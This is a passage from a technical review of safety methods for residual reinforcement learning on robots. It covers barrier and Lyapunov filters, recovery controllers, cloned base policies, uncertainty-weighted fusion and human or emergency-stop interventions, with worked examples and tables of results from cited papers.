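Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If h is the arm's height above the table and β is a quarter per step, the arm may descend by up to 2.5 centimetres in one step from a height of 10 centimetres, and by up to 0.5 centimetres from a height of 2 centimetres. Torque commands affect the height only through the speed, so engineers use a more elaborate version of the rule that also restricts the speed. Under such a rule, the arm approaches the table ever more slowly and never touches it, so a task that requires contact needs a different h, for example one based on force.

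The rate of change of h comes from a model, so an error in the model can make a dangerous action look safe. Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2024), in *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning*, correct a rough model in two ways at once. ("Residual" in their title refers to the model's error, not to a correction of the robot's command.) At each step:

1. The policy proposes an action.
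2. A disturbance observer estimates outside forces, together with whatever model error remains.
3. The filter puts the rough model, a learned estimate of that model's errors and the observer's force into the barrier condition, and solves the quadratic programme.
4. The robot carries out the result, and the program uses the new measurement to improve the learned estimate.

The learned estimate accounts for recurring errors, such as those from a poor tyre model, but it adapts too slowly to deal with a gust of wind. The observer reacts faster but still takes time to adjust after every change. This adjustment is smaller when the learned estimate already covers the recurring errors.

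Kalaria and colleagues tested the filter on a small physical racing car that drove back and forth in an arena 4.2 metres square, with a forbidden circle in the middle. The car had learned in a simulator to reach its goals without hitting the walls, but that training did not include the circle. Each version then trained on the physical car for ten minutes. A violation in the table is one time step inside the circle or outside the arena. The driving times come from the last five minutes.

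| Filter | Violations per trip | Time per trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 146.1 | 5.42 s |
| Barrier with learned model error | 7.33 | 3.42 s |
| Barrier with disturbance observer | 2.60 | 3.47 s |
| Barrier with both | 2.07 | 3.37 s |

The filter removed almost 99% of the violations, and the filtered cars also drove faster. The observer contributed more than the learned model. The gap between 2.60 and 2.07 is small, and Kalaria and colleagues do not report how much the results vary. Their simulations are stronger evidence for combining the observer and the model, because the combination earned the highest reward in every task. About two violations per trip remained with the filter. Its guarantee assumes a known limit on how fast the disturbance can change, but the disturbance from a real car's tyres may change faster than that.

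### A filter around a residual learner

The racing car had no base controller. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, put a filter around the sum of a base command and a residual. In their main experiment, the base is a classical adaptive controller for a simulated two-joint arm, and the residual can add up to 10 newton-metres per joint. The filter uses a Lyapunov quantity V and requires

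(rate of change of V) + αV ≤ 0

so that V shrinks at least at the rate α. For an arm, the rate of change of V is linear in the torques, so the one-line projection formula applies. A network learns V during training, in a mathematical form that cannot become negative. The filter protects only stability, so the arm can still hit a table.

At a load of 0.4 kilograms, near the middle of the training range, the arm's average tracking error was 0.19 radians, compared with 0.42 for the base controller alone. Separate tests of the saved policy showed a smaller reduction of 41%. At loads of 0.8 kilograms and above, also within the training range, the arm did 23% to 28% worse than with the base controller alone. With no load and ordinary friction, the error was 22.1 radians, compared with 0.5 for the base controller.

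Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace that failure partly to the filter itself. The projection formula divides by ‖b‖², where b now measures how strongly the torques affect V. In some states they hardly affect it. If ‖b‖ is 0.001 and the constraint is off by 0.01, the formula gives a correction of 10 newton-metres, and a rounding error is enough to trigger it. The formula also doesn't include the motors' torque limits. Switching the filter off whenever b is very small reduced the instability but did not remove it, so the learned policy probably contributed too. If b is exactly zero, no torque affects V, and the constraint holds only if the arm's own motion already reduces V fast enough.

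At the value tested, a safety margin for model error also raised the tracking error at 0.4 kilograms from 0.25 to 0.44 radians, slightly higher than with no learner. The margin has to reflect the model's real error, because too small a margin lets unsafe actions through and too large a margin makes the filter block the corrections the learner is meant to supply.

### Handing over to a recovery controller

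A filter changes one action at a time, but a robot that has started to tip over may need dozens of coordinated actions to regain its balance. A recovery controller takes full control when the robot leaves a region around its normal posture, brings it back, and then returns control to the learner. In 2022, Yang and colleagues at Google used this approach on legged robots. Daneshmand and colleagues say that work shares a flaw with related methods, which their own method, SafeExplorer, is meant to fix.

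Rescues by the recovery controller create a flaw in the training data. Daneshmand and colleagues train with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. This works only for actions that the policy chose, but during a rescue the recovery controller chooses them. If the program records the controller's actions as the policy's, it adjusts the policy for decisions that the policy did not make. If it instead records what the policy would have done, it may make a lurch towards the floor more likely because the rescue that followed went well.

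SafeExplorer leaves the rescue steps out of the policy update but keeps their consequences in the return. It also replaces the critic's estimate at the moment of takeover. If the robot returns to the region after k steps, the new value is γᵏ times the value of the state in which it returns, because the learner receives no reward during a rescue. For example, if γ = 0.99 and a 20-step rescue ends in a state worth 100, the takeover is worth about 82. Leaving the region thus lowers the learner's return, but far less than a fall does. This target is exact only if the robot and the recovery controller respond the same way every time. SafeExplorer also trains the learner to imitate the recovery controller's actions, but only those from successful rescues.

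The tests used three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves only in a vertical plane; Ant, a four-legged figure; and the four-legged Go1. The switch to the recovery controller depended on how far the robot was from upright, measured by height and tilt. The recovery controllers were networks trained beforehand to make the robot stand up and stay up. The table shows average falls over ten training runs. The last column also includes the falls from training the recovery controller.

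| Robot | Rescues that succeeded | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 97–100% | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21.3-fold |
| Ant | 70–91% | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Go1 | 97–100% | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The last column applies to an engineer who has to train the recovery controller on the same robot. For Ant, it implies roughly 18,000 falls before the main training starts. The larger reductions apply if a recovery controller already exists, can learn in simulation, or is shared by many later training runs. Many robots come with a stand-up routine or a balance controller, so the first condition is realistic.

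The results on Ant also show how much depends on the recovery controller. Daneshmand and colleagues rebuilt two older methods within the same training program, one of them using Yang and colleagues' rule for handling the data. On Go1, both versions fell less than plain PPO but earned less reward than SafeExplorer. On Ant, they fell about 52,000 and 55,000 times, more than PPO without a recovery controller. This is probably because the learner kept entering dangerous states, which the update did not train it to avoid, and the recovery controller often failed to rescue it. Imitating successful rescues solved this problem. When the learner imitated only successful rescues, all ten runs reached the reward that Daneshmand and colleagues had set as the mark of success, compared with at most two of ten without that restriction. These comparisons test how each method treats its data and may be unfair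 to the original methods, which used other algorithms and settings.

On another simulated robot, Walker2D, poor recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO, and the robot did not learn its task. Daneshmand and colleagues advise measuring a recovery controller's success rate before training the learner. A recovery controller is not always necessary. On Ant, a method that only gives the learner a budget for falls had about as few falls as SafeExplorer, but less than half the reward. On Go1, the robot fell more than 37,000 times with the same method.

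Removing the recovery controller after training is a separate risk. On Ant, the finished policy could mostly manage without it. On Go1, the controller still controlled the robot about 5% of the time at the end of training, and the policy performed worse without it. Daneshmand and colleagues treat the controller as a permanent part of the robot.

The experiments all ran in simulation, for 8 to 16 million steps per run, and the paper does not claim that the method is practical on hardware. SafeExplorer is not a residual method, since its learner starts without a base controller. In a residual system, the base controller is an obvious candidate for the recovery role. The program would only have to set the residual to zero when the robot nears danger. This works as long as the robot is still within the base controller's region of attraction.

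### Checking each update instead of each action

Filters and recovery controllers act while the robot moves. Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, put the check between training steps, so that an unsafe set of network weights never becomes the current policy. They start from a certified base controller with a residual of zero, and each accepted update has to keep the combined policy safe:

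1. The program computes an ordinary training update for the residual network.
2. It tries the updated policy on a set of safety-critical scenarios and computes a safety score g for each, where g ≤ 0 means safe.
3. If some score is positive, the program looks for the closest safe update among combinations of recent ones, with an allowance for the fact that g may curve between the points tested.
4. It tests the result. If a score is still positive, the program increases the allowance and repeats the search.

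Suppose the network has a single weight, the current score is −1, and the proposed update changes the weight by 2 and raises the score to +1. If the score changed linearly between these two points, the program could accept half the update. With a modest allowance for curvature (0.1 in the formula Cao and colleagues use), it accepts 44%.

This projection is similar to the one for actions, but it adjusts the policy's weights. Nothing overrides the policy while the robot runs, so the training data record the policy's own actions. For stability, the score measures whether a Lyapunov function of the base controller still decreases fast enough. If it does so throughout a region, the robot cannot leave that region, and the residual has not shrunk the base controller's region of attraction.

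The proof requires this in every state, but the program checks only a finite set of chosen scenarios. Step 2 also runs policies that may be unsafe. Doing this on a physical robot would risk the damage the method is meant to prevent, so the method needs a simulator or a good model. A policy that passes the test also may not be safe once the program adds random exploration noise to its output.

Cao and colleagues tried the method on two small problems. In one, a network had to fit a curve without exceeding a fixed height. In the other, a controller for a mass on a line had to imitate a deliberately harmful teacher. The learned controller moved towards the teacher's behaviour but could still reach the target from the states where the base controller could, while the teacher alone failed from many of those states. This demonstrates the principle clearly, but a mass on a line has two state variables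 and no contacts, and they have not tested the method on a robot.

### How replaced actions affect learning

Whenever the filter changes an action, the learner gets less feedback on the action it proposed. Suppose the arm is again 2.5 centimetres above the table, and the policy proposes −3, −5 or −10. In each case the filter executes −2.5 and the reward is the same, so the learner cannot learn that −3 was nearly right and −10 was far off. Exploration noise around −5 does not help, because −5.3 and −4.7 also become −2.5. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. With several joints, all unsafe proposals along a line perpendicular to the limit become the same action. In the two-joint example, (2, 1) and (3, 3) both become (1.6, 0.2).

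How much this matters depends on where the training program places the filter. It can treat the filter as part of the environment, as residual learning treats the base controller. The algorithm then needs no change, but the critic must learn from experience that a range of proposals has the same value. Alternatively, the program can treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and calculate how the executed action changes with the proposal. Moving a proposal further past the limit does not change the executed action, so the learning signal in that direction is zero. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable result is the same either way. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable remedies this arrangement matched or beat the other in a range of tasks.

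The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to how much the filter changed the action. At 1 per centimetre, the three proposals receive penalties of 0.5, 2.5 and 7.5, so the learner again earns more reward for proposing −3 than −10. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which such penalties often did better than a fixed penalty or none, and a later confirmation on physical quadrotors. The penalty also helps protect hardware, because a learner that proposes fewer unsafe actions depends less on the filter being right. If the penalty is too large, however, the learner will avoid going near the limit even when the task requires it.

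The program must also store an action for the learner to train on. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) gives a rule for choosing it that depends on the algorithm. *On-policy* algorithms such as PPO learn only from actions chosen by their current policy, so they have to store the proposed action. *Off-policy* algorithms can also learn from actions from other sources, so they can store either the proposed action or the executed one. If they store the executed action, the filter serves as an expert to learn from. Kalaria and colleagues broke this rule by storing the executed action with a variant of PPO. Their car still learned, but part of its data described choices that its policy had not made. In residual learning, the stored correction should be the executed action minus the base command. If the base commands −2, the learner adds −1 and the filter allows −2.5, the correction that took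 effect was −0.5.

The same work warns that a learner can come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it. This dependence does no harm if the filter stays in place for the robot's whole working life.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering need not limit how good the final policy can be, although many researchers assume it does. If the filter prevents every violation and restricts the learner no more than that requires, training in the filtered environment converges to the best policy that respects the limits, under the same conditions as ordinary training. The theorem does not specify how many trials this takes, and it assumes that the environment's rules stay the same. It therefore does not cover a filter that is still learning, which changes those rules, or one with a generous margin, which restricts the learner more than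 necessary.

Cirrincione and Fagiolini's learned filter is of the first kind. A companion paper, *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026), states that the filter was active about 70% of the time and presents this as a problem of scaling up to arms with many joints. The original experiment, on a simulated seven-joint Franka Panda arm, suggests a different cause. When training started afresh, the filter intervened in 36% of the steps during the last ten episodes. The figure of about 70% comes from runs that resumed from a partly trained policy and filter. Ten such runs all ended with the filter active about 70% of the time and with tracking errors about 8% to 13% higher than in the fresh run. Nine of them used new variants of the reward or test conditions, and one repeated the reward from the fresh run.

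Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute this to the learned V, which adapts to whichever policy produced its data. The filter then treats departures from the old policy as unsafe, so the learner cannot collect the experience that would correct V. Even in the fresh run, the filter's interventions did not improve accuracy. The error was 1.7% higher than that of the base controller, which had an exact model of the arm and left the learner nothing to improve. Cirrincione and Fagiolini advise retraining the filter from scratch whenever the task or the reward changes.

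## When the base is itself a learned policy

Engineers built most of the base controllers described so far by tuning the feedback or writing down a physical model. This is very hard for tasks such as routing a cable or handing over a soft package, so researchers now often train the base from *demonstrations*. A person steers the robot through the task many times while a program records the robot's measurements and the person's commands. A neural network then learns to predict the commands from the measurements, a method called *behavioural cloning*. Finally, the researchers freeze the network's weights and train a residual policy on top.

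A feedback controller shrinks errors by design, whereas a cloned policy is trained only to match a demonstrator's commands in the states the demonstrator visited. The cloned policy therefore has no known region of attraction, the set of states from which a base controller can bring the robot back to normal operation.

### From hand-built controllers to demonstrations

*Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-built controller with a cloned policy that worked from camera images. The residual network received the base command, the robot's joint measurements and the visual features the base had learned to extract. The tests covered seven simulated tasks, three with a six-joint arm and four with a 28-joint arm and hand.

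The bases succeeded in roughly 30% to 90% of attempts before residual training, and their success rate dropped slightly or not at all when it began. Alakuijala and colleagues conclude that the method is suitable for real robots. When they instead kept training the whole cloned network by reinforcement learning, success fell to almost zero because the untrained critic destroyed the network's visual features. They chose the scale of the corrections and the initial exploration noise by trying values from 0.01 to 1, which may partly explain why residual training reduced success so little at first.

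The pandemic prevented them from testing on a physical robot, and they do not report data on forces or collisions. The trained residual also shortened successful runs by 21% on average, which helps productivity, but a faster arm usually hits harder in a collision.

Alakuijala and colleagues also identify the main weakness of a cloned base: the demonstrations may not include recovery from failure or states near the edge of the workspace. More skilful demonstrators can make this worse because they make fewer mistakes to recover from. In *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), for example, the demonstrations come from an expert that follows one fixed strategy for each part of the task and never shows a recovery.

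### How a small residual can cause a large error

The joint from the discussion of residual bounds shows what can go wrong. Without control, its distance x from the target grows by 10% per step. An engineered base command of −0.6x instead halves that distance each step, so a residual of up to 0.1 can push the joint at most 0.2 from its target.

Now suppose a person demonstrates the same behaviour but never lets the error exceed 0.15. The cloned policy learns to output −0.6x up to that point. Beyond it, the demonstrations do not determine the output. It might level off at −0.09, the last value it learned, or even point the wrong way, say at +0.02. If it points the wrong way, a short burst of exploration is enough to cause a collision:

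1. The joint is on target, and the residual pushes it to 0.1.
2. The base halves the error to 0.05, and the residual adds 0.1. The joint is now at 0.15.
3. The same thing happens again, and the joint reaches 0.075 + 0.1 = 0.175. No demonstration covers this state.
4. The training program switches the residual off. The engineered controller would now bring the joint back to 0.0875. The cloned policy moves it to 1.1 × 0.175 + 0.02 = 0.2125, then to 0.254 and 0.299.
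5. Seven steps after the residual stopped, the error exceeds 0.5, where the joint hits something.

| Base | Largest error with a residual of up to 0.1 | Errors it can correct once the residual stops |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered, always −0.6x | 0.2 | Any size |
| Cloned, levels off at −0.09 | No limit | Below 0.9 |
| Cloned, outputs +0.02 beyond 0.15 | No limit | Up to 0.15 |

Tightening the bound on the residual to 0.15 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.075 would solve the problem here, because the joint would never leave the demonstrated range and the cloned policy would protect it as well as the engineered controller does. But this calculation requires knowing where the range ends. For a policy that works from camera images, the state includes many thousands of pixel values, and a shadow or an unfamiliar object can take the policy outside its training data even while the arm stands still.

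The joint in this example is unstable without control, but errors can also grow in a stable system. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that these errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps because the system and the imperfect policy feed back into each other. Its results also suggest using demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states, which prevents this growth even in an unstable system.

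*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies that kind of broader data and a second remedy, *action chunking*, in which the policy outputs a sequence of commands at once. This leaves fewer decisions at which errors can build up, but the base does not react to new measurements until the sequence ends. The base in *Foresight Residual RL* normally plans 20 commands at a time. In the earlier example of a joint that receives a random push of about 1 degree at every step, a feedback controller kept the typical error at 1.25 degrees. If nothing corrects the pushes for 20 steps, the typical error reaches about 4.5 degrees. When the commands are target positions, the motors' own controllers still pull the joints back to the planned path, but they cannot respond to an object that has slipped.

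*Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2020) trains a cloned policy with a proven region of attraction by rewarding the network both for matching the expert and for having a large region. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* (2026) lets the designer choose how much weight each goal gets. Such proofs need equations for the controlled system, which nobody has for a camera-guided hand picking up a soft package.

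### Gradual exploration in Policy Decorator

Besides limiting each correction to a fixed range, from −α to α, *Policy Decorator* introduces the corrections gradually:

executed action = base command + residual, with probability ε
executed action = base command, otherwise

The probability ε rises steadily from 0 to 1 over H time steps. If H is 400,000, the program adds the residual to one command in four at step 100,000 and to every command from step 400,000 onwards.

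The main purpose of restricting exploration is to keep the learner supplied with successes. In one task, a simulated arm has to insert a peg with a clearance of 3 millimetres and is rewarded only if it succeeds. With unrestricted exploration, the arm almost never does, so the learner gets little information about which corrections help.

With both restrictions, success rose to nearly 100% in most of the eight simulated tasks, for two kinds of cloned base. Ordinary residual learning improved one kind of base in three of six tasks and did poorly with the other. When the researchers tested the restrictions separately, they found that the bound was essential and that the gradual schedule mainly made learning faster. Final success was similar for bounds from 0.03 to 0.1 in stacking cubes and from 0.1 to 0.5 in pushing a chair. If H was too small, training could fail completely.

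There is much less evidence about hardware. The paper reports that the refined policies moved smoothly, while policies trained only by reinforcement learning moved jerkily, but it bases this on videos, not on measured torques or impacts. It calls the residual "safer to incorporate" later in training, but "safer" here means that the robot is less likely to fail the task. All the experiments ran in simulation.

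The schedule could even increase wear on a real robot. Halfway through, the residual switches on or off at about half of all steps. If the residual is a steady 0.1, the command jumps by 0.1 at each switch, and these rapid changes wear the gears. An engineer could avoid this by gradually raising α instead, or by deciding once per attempt whether to use the residual.

### ResFiT on a physical humanoid

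Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, trained a residual directly on a real robot. Their method, ResFiT, has a cloned base with action chunking, but the residual policy computes a new correction at every step. It can therefore react to measurements that arrive while the base is still carrying out its plan. Training works as follows:

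1. The robot runs the base policy with a small amount of random noise to collect its first experience.
2. Residual training then begins, with the base command as an extra input to the residual policy.
3. For each update, the program draws half of its data from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own experience.
4. It makes several updates for every step the robot takes, so each movement teaches the learner more.

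In a simulated task with a box and a lid, this took about 200,000 steps, compared with 40 million for a residual trained with PPO, which cannot reuse old experience in this way. This 200-fold reduction makes training on hardware practical.

The physical robot was a wheeled humanoid with two five-fingered hands and 29 controlled joints. Its success rate at picking up a woolly ball and placing it in a box rose from 14% to 64% after 134 attempts, or about 15 minutes of robot movement. Its success rate at passing a soft package from one hand to the other rose from 23% to 64% after 343 attempts, or about 76 minutes. The testers compared the old and new policies from identical starting positions without knowing which was which.

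Besides the base, this robot had the protection of wrist force sensors that enforced safety limits, a separate program that prevented it from colliding with itself, and an operator who reset the scene after each attempt. Ankile and colleagues describe the base policy as an "implicit safety constraint", because policies trained without it became faster and too aggressive for real use. They do not report how often the force limits stopped the robot, whether any parts wore out, or what happened without these precautions. The experiment shows that residual training on a complex robot can be short and successful, but it cannot separate the base's contribution from that of the sensors and the operator.

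*Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) avoids exploration on the physical robot, partly for safety, by training the residual in simulation and then using it without further training. Its base is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands.

*Residual Compliant Policy* (2026) also trains in simulation, but with the same safety stops as on the real robot and with a penalty for excessive force:

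penalty = w × max(0, measured force − F_max)

Suppose w is 0.1 and F_max is 20 newtons. A contact force of 26 newtons then incurs a penalty of 0.6, and a force below 20 newtons incurs none. F_max is lower than the force at which the robot shuts itself down, so the penalty favors actions that reduce the force before an emergency stop is needed.

### Giving control to the more certain policy

A bound limits the learner equally in familiar and unfamiliar states. Bayesian Controller Fusion, the method by Rana and colleagues that finished one simulated navigation experiment without a collision, instead gives more weight to whichever policy is more certain. The base controller and the learned policy each propose a complete action, and the program combines the two rather than adding a residual to the base command.

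Each proposal is a normal distribution with a mean μ, the preferred action, and a standard deviation σ, the uncertainty. With the subscripts b for the base and l for the learned policy, the combined distribution has

μ = (μ_l σ_b² + μ_b σ_l²) / (σ_b² + σ_l²)
σ² = σ_b² σ_l² / (σ_b² + σ_l²)

Each mean is multiplied by the *other* policy's variance, so the less certain policy has less influence. Suppose the base proposes a speed of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the learned policy proposes 0.8:

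| State | Learned policy's σ | Combined speed | Combined σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar to the learner | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Familiar to the learner | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

The program estimates the learned policy's uncertainty by training ten copies of it from different random starting weights. The copies tend to agree in familiar states and disagree in unfamiliar ones. The base controller's uncertainty comes from the sensor noise, with a minimum value that the designer sets. When this minimum was too low, the base dominated, and when it was too high, the base had hardly any influence. The learner failed to learn in both cases.

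The method makes dangerous actions less likely but does not rule them out, because the robot samples its actions from the combined distribution during training. In the unfamiliar state above, about one action in seven is still faster than the 0.8 that the learned policy proposed.

Combining the learned policy with the base controller worked well on physical robots in deployment. A mobile robot completed two routes through a cluttered office in 135 and 117 seconds, compared with 274 and 277 seconds for the base controller alone. The learned policy alone collided on both routes. On a robot arm, the combination reached its goal in 98.2% of attempts, the same rate as the base controller, compared with 78.6% for the learned policy alone. However, all the training took place in simulation, so the physical robots were never exposed to the risks of exploration.

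Rana and colleagues describe two weaknesses. At the start of training, all ten copies output values near zero, so they agree and appear more certain than they are. The averaging can also be dangerous. If the base steers left around an obstacle and the learned policy steers right with equal certainty, the combined command sends the robot straight toward the obstacle.

The method also assumes a cautious, hand-built base. When Rana and colleagues used a simple controller that headed for the goal and ignored obstacles, the learner still improved, but they considered this base unsuitable for training real robots because it collides with obstacles. A cloned policy may be just as unsuitable in states its demonstrations did not cover. If the designer gives the cloned policy a fixed uncertainty, its commands keep the same weight in those states, however bad they are.

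### Where the learner is needed most

*Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* uses uncertainty in nearly the opposite way. It measures how uncertain the *base* is, and lets the learner act only where that uncertainty is high:

executed action = base command, if the uncertainty is below τ
executed action = base command + residual, otherwise

One measure of uncertainty is the distance from the current state to the nearest state in the demonstrations. Another is the disagreement among several copies of the base policy. The threshold τ shrinks exponentially during training, so the learner gradually gains influence everywhere. With a decay rate of 200,000 steps, τ falls to 37% of its initial value after 200,000 steps and to 14% after 400,000.

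This makes sense for learning, because a correction is most useful where the base does badly. In simulated manipulation tasks, the method learned faster than *Policy Decorator* and usually reached higher success rates. In a task with camera images, ordinary residual learning first dropped to 0% success, while a version that used several copies of the base avoided an early drop. The paper also reports tests of the finished policies on a physical arm, but all exploration took place in simulation, and the paper does not measure collisions or forces.

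The rule's drawback for protecting hardware is that it allows exploration where the base is uncertain, which is also where the base is least able to correct a bad exploratory action. In the joint example, the demonstrated range ends at an error of 0.15. The rule would let the base act alone within that range, where it can correct the learner's mistakes, and allow exploration outside it, where the base pushes the joint further away.

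Keeping the learner out of such states does not solve the problem either. If someone bumps the joint to 0.3, the cloned policy that outputs +0.02 cannot bring it back, but a trained residual could. To stop the error from growing, the residual has to push inward by at least 0.1x + 0.02, which is 0.05 at an error of 0.3. A residual limited to 0.1 can do this for errors below 0.8, but one limited to 0.02 cannot do it anywhere outside the demonstrated range. An untrained residual is as likely to push outward as inward, so a limit large enough to allow recovery may also let the residual damage the robot early in training.

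Uncertainty estimates can also be wrong. The paper assumes that the base is correct when it is certain. This assumption failed in two kitchen tasks whose data included undirected play, where the base could be close to its training data and still do the wrong thing. When uncertainty was measured by distance from the training data, residual learning did not improve on the base in these tasks. Disagreement between copies of the base was a better measure.

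*Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) adds a different check to a frozen VLA. Before executing a bounded correction, it compares the critic's predicted values for the base and corrected actions. This can block corrections predicted to do harm. But the critic learns from the same experience, and as Ankile and colleagues note, critics often overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions. The check may therefore be least reliable in the states where the robot most needs it.

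When neither the base nor the learner has experience of a state, no weighting of the two makes exploration safe. The robot then needs outside help from an automatic recovery controller or a person.

### Human corrections in Res-HIL

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) lets an operator watch a real robot arm during residual training and override it at any time with a space mouse, a joystick-like device that moves in all directions. The operator is supposed to intervene when the current motion is likely to cause failure, damage or a situation the robot cannot recover from, and to let go once the robot is back in a recoverable state.

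Each intervention teaches the learner in two ways. The program calculates the correction that would have produced the operator's command:

target residual = human command − base command

If the base moves the gripper 3 millimetres to the left and the operator moves it 1 millimetre to the right, the target for the residual policy is 4 millimetres to the right. The program trains the policy to imitate this correction, in addition to the usual reinforcement learning. It also penalises the three actions just before the takeover by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, with the largest penalty for the last one. These penalties apply only to the first two interventions in an attempt, so that they do not outweigh the reward of 10 for success.

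The cloned base learned from 20 demonstrations, and the residual started at zero. The arm then trained for 20 minutes on the easy peg task and 45 minutes on each of the others. The table shows final success rates, averaged over three training runs. HIL-SERL is an earlier method that uses human interventions to help train a complete policy without a frozen base.

| Task | Base, 20 demonstrations | Base, 100 demonstrations | ResFiT, 100 demonstrations | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL |
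|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole, easy | 36% | 84% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg in hole, hard | 28% | 60% | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Fitting a vent lid | 44% | 80% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Cable, two cameras | 46% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Cable, three cameras | 70% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Base policies cloned from 100 demonstrations succeeded in 60% to 92% of attempts by themselves, but almost never after residual training without human help (the ResFiT column). This conflicts with the large improvements that Ankile and colleagues measured on their humanoid. The developers of a competing method ran the ResFiT test, and better settings or longer training might have helped. The result still shows that a good base can lose its performance once a learner starts changing its commands.

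Imitating the human corrections mattered more than the gentle start provided by zero initialisation. In separate tests on the easy peg task, training without zero initialisation still reached 100% success but took 16 minutes instead of 8. Without imitation of the corrections, success was only 20% after 30 minutes.

Iavorskaia and colleagues do not report contact forces or damage, but the vent task gives some indirect evidence. The robot had to insert one edge of the lid before the other, because pushing it straight through could damage the parts. HIL-SERL sometimes pushed it through anyway and would have scored 100% if this had counted as success. Its successful attempts averaged 2.0 seconds, compared with 6.0 for Res-HIL. This fits Ankile and colleagues' observation that policies without a base become faster and more aggressive.

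The operator has to pay attention throughout training, even though the share of time under human control approached zero on the easy task. Collecting 100 demonstrations of the cable task took about an hour. At that rate, 20 take 12 minutes, so Res-HIL needed about 57 minutes of human time in total. For about the same human time, its success rate was 8 percentage points higher with either camera set-up. On the hard peg task, Res-HIL needed about 51 minutes instead of 30, but its success rate was 96% instead of 60%.

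A person is also too slow to prevent some kinds of damage. The arm receives seven commands a second, so if an operator takes a third of a second to react, it receives about two more before they intervene. If the arm moves at 10 centimetres per second, it travels more than 3 centimetres in that time. An operator can stop the arm when a peg is slowly jamming, but cannot react in time to prevent a sudden impact and cannot see a gear wearing out.

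Res-HIL replaces the robot's command with the human operator's, whereas *HiL-ResRL* (2026) adds the operator's command to the base command. If the base moves the gripper down by 2 centimetres and the operator commands 1 centimetre up, the gripper still moves down by 1 centimetre. The operator has to cancel the base's movement before the gripper can move up, which is a disadvantage in an emergency.

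### Learning from an emergency stop

Some robots are too complicated to steer by hand, but almost anyone can press a button to stop them. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) presents Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), which learns from such stops alone. The "residual" in its name is a change to the reward, not a correction added to the robot's command. Each stop counts as −1 and everything else as 0. RIFT then retrains the policy to avoid stops while staying close to its original behaviour.

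The second requirement is important because a robot can avoid stops without doing its job. Suppose a landing craft chooses a fast descent 60% of the time, a slow descent 30% and hovering 10%, and the operator stops every fast descent. For a single decision, RIFT multiplies the original probability of each action by

e^(−φ/ω)

where φ is the chance that the operator stops the action and ω sets how strongly the policy holds on to its original behaviour. With ω = 0.5, the probability of a fast descent is multiplied by 0.135 and the others stay the same. After rescaling so that they add up to 100%, the probabilities are 17% for a fast descent, 62% for a slow one and 21% for hovering. The craft still prefers landing to hovering by three to one. A method that only avoids stops would have no reason to prefer either.

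Pronovost and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated lunar lander. When the stops only prevented fast descents near the ground, a method that learned from stops alone stayed in the air, while RIFT landed. RIFT also worked well with delayed stops, which matters because people need time to react. However, it depends on a useful original policy. When the researchers started from a policy that had learned only to avoid stops and succeeded almost 50% of the time, RIFT did not noticeably improve it.

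The experiments used simulated operators and no physical robots, so they do not measure how tiring the work would be for people or how reliably they would do it. Pressing a button takes less skill than steering with a space mouse, but the operator can stop a dangerous action only after the robot has begun it. Stopping the robot also does not return it to a safe state, and can make a walking robot fall.

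## Where the protection fails

A base controller protects a robot only while certain assumptions hold. Some of the failures below have happened on physical robots, some have happened only in simulation, and others are only inferred from how the controllers work. Much of the hardware evidence comes from robots that learned without a base controller, because few papers on residual learning report damage counts.

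### Running out of motor strength

In the earlier example of a joint whose error grows by 10% per step, the base controller could command any correction it needed. Real motors have a maximum torque. Suppose the base controller still asks for −0.6x but can deliver at most 0.1 in either direction. Once the error exceeds about 0.17, the correction stays at 0.1, and on the positive side

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − 0.1

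The error grows by 0.1x per step and the motor removes 0.1, so the joint returns only from errors below 1. This is the edge of its region of attraction. A residual of 0.05 that pushes outward leaves a net correction of 0.05, and the joint then returns only from errors below 0.5. If the motor also loses strength, the range shrinks further:

| Most the base can deliver | Recoverable error without a residual | Recoverable error with an opposing residual of 0.05 |
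|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

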